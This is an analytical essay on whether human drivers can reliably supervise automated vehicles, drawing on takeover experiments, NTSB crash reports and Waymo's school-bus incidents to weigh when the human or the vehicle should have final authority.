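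The model gave at least one second's warning in 80.5% of the 200 collisions and at least two seconds' warning in 58.5%. A simple forecast that assumed every vehicle would keep its speed and direction did so in 19.5% and 15%, respectively. Two seconds could be enough for a car to brake or to resist a dangerous lane change.

However, all 200 takeovers in the test ended in a collision, so it measures how often the model catches a crash but not how often it would raise a false alarm. Suppose one takeover in 1,000 on real roads leads to a crash, and the model catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of safe takeovers. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would then be right. A car that interfered with the steering at every warning could cause more crashes than it prevented.

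Sun and colleagues also checked their model against eye movements. When the model indicated that a driver was misjudging distances, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal too. But many of these matches would occur by chance, because the researchers classify gaze as abnormal at least 35% of the time and count any overlap between a period of misjudgment and a period of abnormal gaze as a match.

Azimi and colleagues looked for signs of readiness in the body and brain. They put 38 drivers, with an average age of 28, through six takeovers in a simulator. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car that blocked a lane. Before each takeover, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory test that had them compare each item they heard with the one two steps earlier. Sensors recorded sweating, heart rhythm and blood flow at the front of the brain.

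The type of hazard made the most difference. Drivers took longer to deal with the pedestrian, and their manoeuvres varied more. The conversation and memory test affected their driving less, and the body and brain measurements showed less consistent patterns.

Part of the difference between hazards may come from the scenes, since a driver can go around a parked wreck immediately but may have to wait for a person. Even so, the result suggests that a car needs information about the hazard as well as a camera pointed at the driver. The same alert driver may be ready to pass a crashed car but not to find the open lane in a confusing work zone. The practical obstacles are also considerable. Even in a laboratory, Azimi and colleagues had to discard the brain recordings of nine drivers because of a mistake in collecting them.

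### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies Zhang and colleagues analyzed used a real car. Simulators are safe and repeatable, and they are probably reliable for finding which conditions slow drivers down, but less so for measuring exactly how many seconds drivers take. Drivers may respond more slowly in a simulator because they know a crash can't hurt them, or faster because they know the experiment is about takeovers and are waiting for the alert.

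Participants are also often students, especially in studies that use the simpler simulators universities own, and few studies involve lorries. Hardly any experiment reproduces the hours of uneventful driving that would come before a real request to take over.

The results of takeover experiments are especially hard to apply to map errors because of the hazards they use. Many use a broken-down or crashed vehicle, which drivers understand as soon as they look up. A map error may leave drivers in a situation that is harder to interpret, such as old lane markings that lead one way and cones that lead another. The work zone in Sun and colleagues' experiment is closer to this, but drivers knew after the first few trials that they had to move right. Such experiments also leave out silent failures, in which the system doesn't warn the driver.

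Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real traffic, reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. This is less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' studies, but these were presumably safety drivers, whose times are little guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

Records from the Level 3 cars that Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold to the public would be much more useful. For every request to take over, researchers would need to know why the car issued it, how much time remained, what the driver had been doing, and when the driver looked up, touched the controls and regained steady control. They would also need the speed and position of surrounding traffic, including vehicles behind. The records should include drivers who never responded, and should identify each owner's first request and every case in which the map and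 sensors disagreed.

The number of records matters because dangerous cases are rare. If researchers observe *n* independent takeovers and none goes badly wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one urgent takeover in 10,000 ends in a serious error would therefore require about 30,000 urgent takeovers with no such errors. Sun and colleagues' experiment was large for its field but included only 1,312 takeovers.

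Carmakers could also run a fairly safe experiment on the road. When a car knows that its driver's exit is several kilometres away, it could randomly give 10, 20 or 30 seconds' warning and record how well the driver takes over. This would show whether very long warnings lead drivers to ignore requests.

It would not settle the dispute over whether to have a fallback driver, because that dispute depends on urgent cases. For those, it would be useful to compare takeovers with similar situations in which nobody responded and the car dealt with the hazard itself. If drivers mostly get into trouble because they respond too late, better sensors and longer warnings could make Level 3 defensible. If they crash after responding promptly, as the driver in Sun and colleagues' example did, an earlier alert may not be enough, and it might be safer for the car to keep control.

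## Whether a driver notices an error the vehicle has not reported

A car following a wrong map issues no takeover request, so the driver has to notice the error unprompted. The case for having a driver supervise depends on people doing this reliably. In experiments most drivers do, but a sizeable minority look at the hazard and act too late or not at all, because they expect the car to handle it.

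### Why a better system is harder to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch it and step in when it fails. But even motivated people struggle to watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and they lose practice at the job they may suddenly have to do. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) apply this irony to cars in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, arguing that the better the automation, the less attentive drivers are and the less able they are to take back control.

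Even an alert driver can miss an error by overtrusting the car, which means relying on it more than its performance justifies. The driver may also hold a specific mistaken belief, for instance that a car which brakes for moving traffic will brake for anything in its lane. A camera may detect wandering eyes but not a mistaken belief about what the software handles.

The irony doesn't mean that improving the software is a mistake, because errors may become rarer faster than drivers become worse at catching them.

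Trust also uses up time. Suppose a driver sees a stationary car ahead and waits to find out whether their own car will brake for it. A working system that brakes gently, at *a* metres per second squared, can wait until it is *v*²/2*a* metres away. Until then it drives exactly like a system that has missed the obstacle. A driver who brakes hard, at *b*, can still stop from *v*²/2*b* metres away. The time between those two points is

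(*v*/2) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 8, this is 2.0 seconds at 70 km/h and 3.8 seconds at 130 km/h. In that time the driver has to notice that the car is not braking, conclude that it won't, and press the pedal.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Victor and his colleagues, all then at Volvo Cars, tested this situation in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The crash results come from 76 drivers in two of the experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzes those two experiments and gives most of the detail.

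Each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes on a track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The automation was a safety driver hidden at controls in the back seat, so it worked very well. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and gave examples of things the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixteen participants got these instructions in writing and 60 in classroom training. Anyone who looked away too often or for too long got a reminder.

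After half an hour, the drivers came over a crest and could see either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car in their lane, about 206 metres ahead, or roughly 11 seconds away. The lead car hid the obstacle again from about 8 seconds away, then swerved out of the lane and revealed it 60 metres ahead. By the calculation above, a gently braking car would have begun to slow at 63 metres. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

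Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Requiring 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference.

| Drivers who crashed | Hands allowed off the wheel | Hands required on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflatable car | 3 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Rubbish bag | 9 of 31 | 4 of 15 |

The timing of the drivers' reactions suggests that supervision broke down between noticing a problem and acting on it. Afterwards, the researchers asked each driver how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Drivers with high trust first showed surprise about 7.6 seconds before reaching it, and those with low trust about 7.3 seconds before, so both groups noticed something odd at nearly the same time. But the typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and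 the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. None of the drivers who crashed braked, and only about half had begun to steer by impact.

The 46 high-trust drivers had all 21 crashes, and the 26 low-trust drivers had none. In a follow-up that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, even though they had been told it would not.

These drivers noticed the obstacle but did not notice that the car had failed to detect it. That failure is harder to notice because the only sign of it is that the car does not slow down.

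The trust result calls for some caution because the drivers answered after they knew the outcome, and someone who has just hit an inflatable car has a reason to report having relied on the automation. Hitting a rubbish bag is not always a mistake in ordinary driving, though drivers hit the inflatable car just as often. The track had no other traffic, a researcher sat in the back, and the drivers knew they were in a study. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate in these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Neither experiment had a group driving manually, so we can't tell how many of the 21 drivers who crashed would have done so without automation.

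### Silent failures in simulators

Other experiments do compare supervised automation with manual driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that people supervising a hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving themselves, with less time left before a collision. Most people driving manually acted in anticipation of a hazard. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a similar result for adaptive cruise control that failed without warning. Compared with drivers using ordinary cruise control, those used to the car braking for traffic let the vehicle in front loom larger before they braked.

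*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of silent failures in these sources. Forty-eight drivers familiar with driver assistance each experienced six failures in a moving simulator. One occurred at a construction zone on a straight road, and the others involved pedestrians and vehicles, some hidden at first behind a parked car or an advertising board. Drivers could see either the hazard or a clue to it for 8 to 15 seconds.

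In 32 of the 218 failures in the results, or about 15%, the driver never took over. Drivers were much more likely to miss a failure at night or when the hazard was hidden at first. The 15% is lower than Volvo's 28%, but the test was easier to pass because the simulator paused as soon as the driver braked or steered, and the researchers counted that as a success. On average, drivers took over only about 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened, so some of the successes would probably have been crashes. The drivers had also practised on a silent failure beforehand and then faced six more in one session, which should have made them unusually suspicious.

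Wrong lane-keeping is closer to a map error. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Louw and others in which the car silently stopped keeping its lane. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of the lane more. In that situation, the driver can still notice the car drifting. A car that follows last month's lane layout through a work zone moves smoothly, so the driver has to compare its path with the cones to see that anything is wrong. Drivers who follow a bad navigation route into danger, as in the "Death by GPS" cases, may get no clue from the car's motion.

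### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the driver assistance switched off, with video of the road and records of the pedals, steering and speed. The recordings come from openpilot, add-on driver-assistance software that either drives the car or logs what the factory system does. About two-thirds of the clips involve factory systems.

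Drivers often take over for reasons other than an error, such as to turn or stop at a red light. The researchers reviewed the clips and kept 6,206 in which the car was only keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6% of these clips with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the system was still on, typically less than a tenth of a second before it switched off.

They also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers to find out what had prompted them.

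- In 43%, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead.
- In 11%, another vehicle had suddenly cut in.
- In 2%, there was a danger sign or other warning.

In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, a vehicle clearly visible in the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared in it late, or didn't match it. These may well be silent failures that the driver caught, though the recordings aren't enough to establish which part of the system was at fault.

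The drivers often caught the problem late. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Among the rapid-closing cases, 40% came within two seconds of a collision. But about three-quarters of these 2,031 conflicts were over within five seconds.

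Wang and Zhou also used the drivers' braking after takeovers to model how a person would have handled the approach. They then measured how much faster the assisted car was closing the gap than a person would have under that model. The larger this excess, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second. This fits the idea that drivers give the car some leeway and step in once it goes beyond what they would do themselves. But adding the measure improved prediction only slightly. The score for distinguishing takeovers from non-takeovers rose from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

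The data set is less informative about closed lanes than its size suggests, because the researchers excluded takeovers followed by an intentional lane change. That exclusion removes drivers who read a closure sign early and calmly change lanes, which is what supervision requires. These drivers would also be unlikely to appear among the safety-critical cases, which may partly explain why warning signs are so rare in those cases.

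### The errors that a takeover record leaves out

The quantity that matters for supervision is

errors that drivers caught ÷ (errors caught + errors missed)

A takeover record shows, at best, how many errors drivers noticed, but not what share of the total that was. If a driver doesn't notice an error, there is no takeover to record. Two fleets could have identical records of 100 takeovers in response to errors, even if the cars in one made 105 errors and drivers missed 5, while the cars in the other made 400 and drivers missed 300. Nearly all of those 300 could have ended harmlessly because the lane happened to be empty.

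Even the numerator includes unintended takeovers. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one owner complained that it was hard not to switch off Tesla's Autopilot by accident while turning the wheel to prove their hands were on it.

Crash reports have the opposite bias because they include only errors that drivers missed, and only the few of those that led to a crash. They can still show in detail how a driver missed an error.

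### Tempe and Mountain View

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. She was not at a crosswalk, and the software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross elsewhere until Uber changed it after the crash. Uber had also designed the system to leave emergency braking to the safety driver.

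The safety driver was looking down towards a phone and looked up about one second before impact. Records show that the driver's account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The view was clear, and the car was about 107 metres away, travelling at 45 miles per hour, when the software first detected the woman. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in 29 metres, so an attentive driver could have waited almost four seconds before braking and still stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

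This driver had completed Uber's three-week training, which included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The driver had since completed the same route 73 times in automated mode and received a bonus for good performance. The NTSB calls the distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". The show was already playing when the trip began, so declining vigilance during the trip can't explain the distraction. Trust built up over the earlier trips seems likelier, along with the small chance of getting caught. Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the driver, but managers seldom checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's.

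Five days later, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. A paved triangle called a gore separates the main lanes there from an exit on the left. The car steered into the gore and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing its driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the steering to Autopilot's limitations. It also includes a picture of a faded lane marking at the site, and the fading probably helps explain why the system treated the gore as a lane.

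The driver did not respond, which the NTSB attributes to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a phone game. The car's monitoring of the driver was ineffective and made it easier for him to stop paying attention. A driver looking ahead would have had a good chance of noticing the car leave its lane, which is a more obvious error than a failure to brake.

A camera system that detected when a driver looked down and required a response might have prevented the deaths in Tempe and Mountain View, where the drivers weren't watching the road. In the last seconds before impact, it would not have helped the drivers who crashed on Volvo's track, because they were already looking.

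### Whether monitoring, training or partial engagement helps

Victor and colleagues found that the monitoring reminders in their study kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, but this wasn't enough to prevent the crashes. Monitoring may be more useful for finding the drivers who are most at risk. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the same drives in which three habits during the first 30 minutes were associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. A car could switch off its assistance for drivers with these habits, though we would first need to know how many safe drivers share them.

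The driver-monitoring systems on sale don't always detect when a driver looks away from the road. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says the usual method, measuring how the driver handles the steering wheel, is inadequate, and notes that the United States has no performance standards for driver monitoring. Newer hands-free systems can't rely on the wheel. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in separate fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered, and NTSB found that the monitoring had missed glances away from the road. NTSB reports that the Philadelphia driver was also drunk and driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone, so better gaze tracking would have addressed only part of the problem.

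The limited evidence on training is discouraging. Volvo's drivers had heard that the car couldn't handle objects in its lane, and Uber's driver had practised for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Neither case compares trained drivers with untrained ones, so training may have helped some people, but it clearly didn't make supervision dependable. Watching the car get everything right for half an hour, or for 73 trips, perhaps affects drivers more than being told about a limit.

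On Volvo's track, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel had no measurable effect. With the requirement, 30% of drivers crashed, compared with 26% without it, and both groups steered at about the same time. But the groups had only 30 and 46 drivers. A trial would need about 130 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the crash share, from 28% to 14%. Hands on the wheel may also help more with some errors than with others. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study of a silent drift out of the lane, in which drivers intervened more successfully if the car required those who ignored its visual reminders to put their hands on the wheel. That makes sense, because drivers can feel a wrong turn through the wheel but not a failure to brake. The Delft experiment on shared steering, in which George and colleagues found a modest safety benefit, also used a car that steered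 wrongly.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the car's errors visible instead. They projected coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line along its planned path, or both. If a pedestrian had no box, or the green line ran through them, the driver could see the failure before the car's motion revealed it. Drivers reported better awareness of the situation with the boxes. The path line, with or without boxes, mainly increased their trust in the car, even though the car failed in every event the researchers measured. None of the displays had a statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Further modelling suggested an indirect benefit through awareness, but with only 12 drivers per display, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

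de Winter and colleagues propose reversing the roles. The person drives, a camera watches their eyes, and the automation takes control only when they are distracted. The driver then has no need to guess whether the car has noticed a hazard, because the driver is the one dealing with it. This gives up most of the comfort that people buy driver assistance for, but it may be a better use of the same equipment.

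### How to count the errors that drivers miss

Settling the question requires a list of errors compiled without relying on the driver's reaction. Such a list is feasible for closed lanes, because road agencies record where and when crews close a lane, and many cars record their position, speed and whether the assistance is on. A researcher could match the two sets of records to find every case in which an assisted car kept heading for a closed lane when it should have slowed or moved over, then count how often the driver stepped in early, stepped in late or did nothing. Drivers on the same roads without assistance would provide the comparison.

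This would work less well for closures that nobody logged, which may also be the hardest for drivers. Reviewers could find some of these closures by watching a random sample of video, including long stretches with no takeover.

Road data can't show why drivers miss errors or which remedy works, so a larger version of Volvo's experiment would also be worthwhile. It should recruit owners who have used driver assistance for months and tell them as little as ethics allows. Each should face only one unexpected error, either an obstacle or a lane that has moved, because people who have just seen one failure will look for the next. Researchers should randomly assign the monitoring, the training and the type of steering, and have one group drive manually. Supervision would be a reasonable safeguard against a wrong map if well-monitored owners missed hardly more errors than manual drivers, but not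 if a quarter of them still watched the car drive into the cones, even with careful instructions in the manual to pay attention.

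## Who is right more often when the human and the vehicle disagree

A driver who notices something odd and acts in time can still be mistaken. The car may have detected traffic cones ahead and be about to change lanes, or it may be leaving room for a cyclist the driver hasn't seen. Whether overrides make the road safer depends on how often the driver is right in such disagreements and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

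### When an override is worth making

The comparison that tells a car whether to slow down for a possibly closed lane also works for overrides. If *p* is now the probability that the vehicle is wrong when a person objects, overriding it is the better choice on average when

*p* × (harm that the override avoids) > (1 − *p*) × (harm that a mistaken override causes)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with something unusual. A person watching it objects to 90% of those errors, but also to 2% of its correct decisions. In 100,000 encounters, the person objects to 90 of the 100 errors and to about 1,998 of the 99,900 correct decisions. Only 90 of those 2,088 objections, or about 4%, are right. Acting on all of them reduces total harm only if an uncorrected error does more than about 22 times as much harm as a mistaken override.

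This person accepts 98% of the vehicle's correct decisions but is still wrong in 96% of the disagreements, because the vehicle so rarely makes a mistake.

Now suppose the vehicle asks for help only when it is unsure, and its plan would be wrong in one in five of those cases. In 100,000 requests, the same person objects to 18,000 of the 20,000 bad plans and 1,600 of the 80,000 good ones, so about 92% of the objections are right.

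| Situation | Vehicle errs in | Person objects to correct decisions | Objections that are right | Override pays if an error is at least this harmful, relative to a mistaken override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested, general unease | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 22 times |
| The same, with better software | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.4% | 222 times |
| Unrequested, clear evidence such as a closure sign | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90% | One-ninth |
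| The vehicle has asked for help | 1 in 5 | 2% | 92% | One-eleventh |

As the software improves, a person's vague objections become less likely to be right, even if their judgement stays the same. But a person who can read "ramp closed" on a sign has far stronger evidence than one who merely dislikes how close a lorry is, and may well be right even if the vehicle hasn't asked them to take over. Drivers should therefore get different advice for the two cases, but an instruction to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable treats both the same.

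The kind of override matters as much as the odds that the vehicle is wrong. If a false alarm means a few seconds of gentle braking and a missed error could kill a road worker, the missed error is far more than 22 times as harmful, so slowing down makes sense even when the chance of an error is 4%. Swerving into the next lane at those odds usually doesn't, because a mistaken swerve can do as much damage as the error it was meant to prevent.

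Even braking can be risky. In August 2015, a Google test car slowed for a pedestrian, and the employee inside then braked by hand. Another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the employee went to hospital with mild whiplash, according to MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* (2015).

The person's approval is also more likely to be wrong when the vehicle has asked for it. In the example, the person approves 2,000 of the 20,000 bad plans, so about 1 in 40 approved plans is dangerous. When the vehicle hasn't asked, only about 1 in 10,000 of the decisions the person lets pass is dangerous.

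### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car behaved correctly at a school bus, then sent a request of this kind to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. According to NTSB's preliminary account, the bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has two through-lanes each way and no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

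The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three drivers then overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant a question about the bus's signals, and a fourth driver passed the car in the next lane. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on, followed by a driver behind it. The software had at first responded correctly to the signals, which five drivers and the remote assistant had misread or ignored.

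The other drivers who passed the bus may also have added to the car's uncertainty. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that they prompted the question. NTSB gives only the order of events, but the explanation is plausible because traffic that keeps moving past a bus is some evidence that its signals are off.

How much should one "No" have counted for? Suppose that the software put the chance of active signals at 80% when it asked, and that assistants get 2% of such questions wrong. After a "No", the chance that the signals are still active is

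(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98), or about 7.5%

On these numbers, 1 in 13 such answers would send the car past a bus that is loading children, even though the assistants are 98% accurate. Waiting needlessly would delay the car by perhaps a minute, so it should have stayed where it was or asked someone else. The NTSB has not published the software's confidence level or what the assistant could see.

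All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it is right, because a car tends to request guidance when its evidence is weak. The office also suggests that a slow connection may have given the assistant outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the bus was stationary throughout and the usual delay to Waymo's American centres is a fraction of a second.

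### The software errors behind recall 25E084

A month before the assistant's mistake, Waymo had recalled its cars over a fault that could make them pass school buses without any human input.

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because it wrongly determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

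On 22 September, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. It continued along the other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report of the incident led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. The recall filing doesn't identify the incidents it covers by city, but the car's behaviour in Atlanta resembles the fault it describes.

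In these cases, a person holding the brake would have been right, and the override would have had almost no downside. In January, the person was wrong and the car should have stayed stopped. A camera on the bus would record a car stopping and then going in both situations, so a count of violations doesn't reveal whether the human or the software made the mistake.

Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The update didn't end the violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives the district's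 count as 23 by the end of January.

Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, the fault in the recall can't explain them, because Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route around the buses. By the decision rule, the district had a fairly good case. A few hours without service each day is a modest loss if the cars have a known fault around children and the company isn't yet sure it has fixed it.

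Waymo says its cars do better than people around school buses, but Koopman's rough estimate is that they have done worse, perhaps by a factor of ten. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying that Austin's human drivers used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. If they committed about 5,000 in the first half of the school year, Waymo's two dozen violations would equal about 0.5% of that number. Waymo's cars would then have matched human drivers only if they made up about 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped buses. That share seems high for one taxi fleet, but Koopman's estimate is hard to check because Waymo hasn't published how often its cars met stopped buses in Austin.

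The federal inquiries are still open. On 9 November 2026 the regulator announced a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the violations it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) explains that the query replaces the October 2025 investigation and is not a finding of a defect. The total number of incidents is withheld from the public version of the filing.

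The fact that most of the violations came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and almost a year has passed since, so a much lower rate of violations could still produce a larger number. Waymo told Reuters that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody catches it. For this question, it would be more useful to know how many of the later incidents followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant, because no software update to the bus-yielding behaviour would have prevented those.

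The NTSB opened a separate inquiry in January 2026 that could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News. The agency had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account.

### The motorcyclist and the red light

An unrequested override can injure someone when the car's own plan was safe. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 miles per hour in the middle lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View. A car on the left began to move into the minivan's lane to get around a box truck. In California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), Waymo states that the test driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and began to change lanes to the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 miles per hour had just entered that lane to overtake. The minivan's right rear corner hit the motorcycle, and the rider went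 to hospital.

Waymo later simulated what its software would have done without the takeover. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that the minivan would have slowed and moved slightly within its lane, and that no collision would have occurred. The system had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle.

The test driver correctly saw the merging car as a hazard but responded the wrong way. Braking would have avoided the car on the left without moving into a lane where the driver had failed to notice a motorcycle. Waymo's simulation warrants some caution, because the company had an interest in the result and gave few details, and any such simulation must assume how other drivers would have reacted. Still, the car could plausibly have avoided this crash by slowing from 21 miles per hour and staying in its lane.

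A remote assistant may have sent another Waymo car through a red light in 2024. The company blamed an incorrect prompt from an assistant, according to *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. This is probably the event in a crash report that Waymo filed that January, summarised in NHTSA (2024), though the report doesn't mention remote assistance.

In that report, a Waymo car in San Francisco was waiting at a red light when it started to move forward. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The moped's rider braked too, fell on the wet road, and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries.

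If the two accounts describe the same event, the car accepted a wrong answer about the light, then limited the damage by detecting the moped itself.

### Interventions that prevented harm

Cases like these give a biased picture of human judgement, because a mistaken override that injures someone leads to a crash report, while a good one usually ends in an uneventful trip and no report.

In a 2020 report, Waymo examined its driving in the Phoenix area, most of it with safety drivers, and simulated what would have happened if those drivers had not taken over. It counted 18 real contacts with other road users or objects, and another 29 that occurred only in the simulations. If the simulations are right, the safety drivers prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or about 62%.

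Waymo expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Nearly all involved a mistake or a broken rule by another road user, so in many of them the safety driver was compensating for that person's error, and the automated car may have made none. The safety drivers were also trained employees supervising software that is now six years old. The share of contacts they prevented is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary owner would achieve with a car today. To use that share in the decision rule, one would also need to know how many times the simulated car would have been fine without the takeover, and how many contacts the takeovers caused.

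More recent studies have collected more takeovers but do not make the same comparison. Wang and Zhou's 16,446 recordings from 2026 show what happened after drivers took over, but not what the assisted cars would have done otherwise.

Controlled tests avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance that the car will fail. On Volvo's test track, where the car would not brake for an obstacle, 55 of 76 drivers avoided it, and all 55 were right to intervene. The test did not measure how often the same drivers would have taken the wheel if the car had been about to steer around the obstacle by itself.

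People outside the car have also intervened, though even with video it can be unclear whether they changed what the car did. In April 2024, a Waymo taxi carrying a passenger in San Francisco crossed into the oncoming lane to overtake a group on scooters and unicycles, and stayed there. heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* describes a unicyclist who moved in front of the taxi and apparently guided it back after a good 30 seconds. According to The Washington Times (2024), the taxi had already returned to its lane when the unicyclist tried to stop it. The unicyclist was right that the taxi had stayed on the wrong side too long, as Waymo accepted, but may not have caused it to return.

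The highway patrol officers who blocked a Waymo car on Interstate 280 are a clearer example, because they had closed the road themselves. An officer's objection should rank at least as high as the closure sign in the table.

### Whether the vehicle should ever have the last word

The vehicle may also detect that the person is about to make a mistake. Toshiyuki Inagaki has long argued that neither humans nor machines should hold final authority in every situation. One of his examples is an airliner that loses an engine during its take-off run. The crew may have only a second or two to choose between braking and continuing, and braking too late can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Inagaki argued that the pilots should choose if they have enough time, but that the automation should be able to choose by itself when there is too little time for a person to understand the problem and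 act.

A simple comparison captures the idea. Let *h* be the chance that a person who acts in time makes the right choice, *q* the chance that the person does act in time, and *m* the chance that the machine chooses correctly, always in time. If a late choice is as bad as a wrong one, the machine should decide when

*m* > *q* × *h*

Suppose the person chooses correctly 98% of the time (*h*) and the machine 90% (*m*). The person should then decide only if the chance of acting in time (*q*) is above 92%. A driver might meet that standard with ten seconds' notice, but almost certainly wouldn't with one. In a confusing work zone, where the machine might choose correctly only half the time, the person should decide whenever *q* is above 51%. Whether Inagaki's argument favors the machine therefore depends on the time available and the kind of scene.

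Atkins (2009), in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, proposes a stricter version in which the human keeps final authority until the system predicts "grave" risk. The automation then takes over as late as it safely can, and only to return the vehicle to a safe state. It must warn the person first if there is time. Atkins developed the idea with aircraft that were damaged or about to fly into the ground, and suggested that it could carry over to road vehicles.

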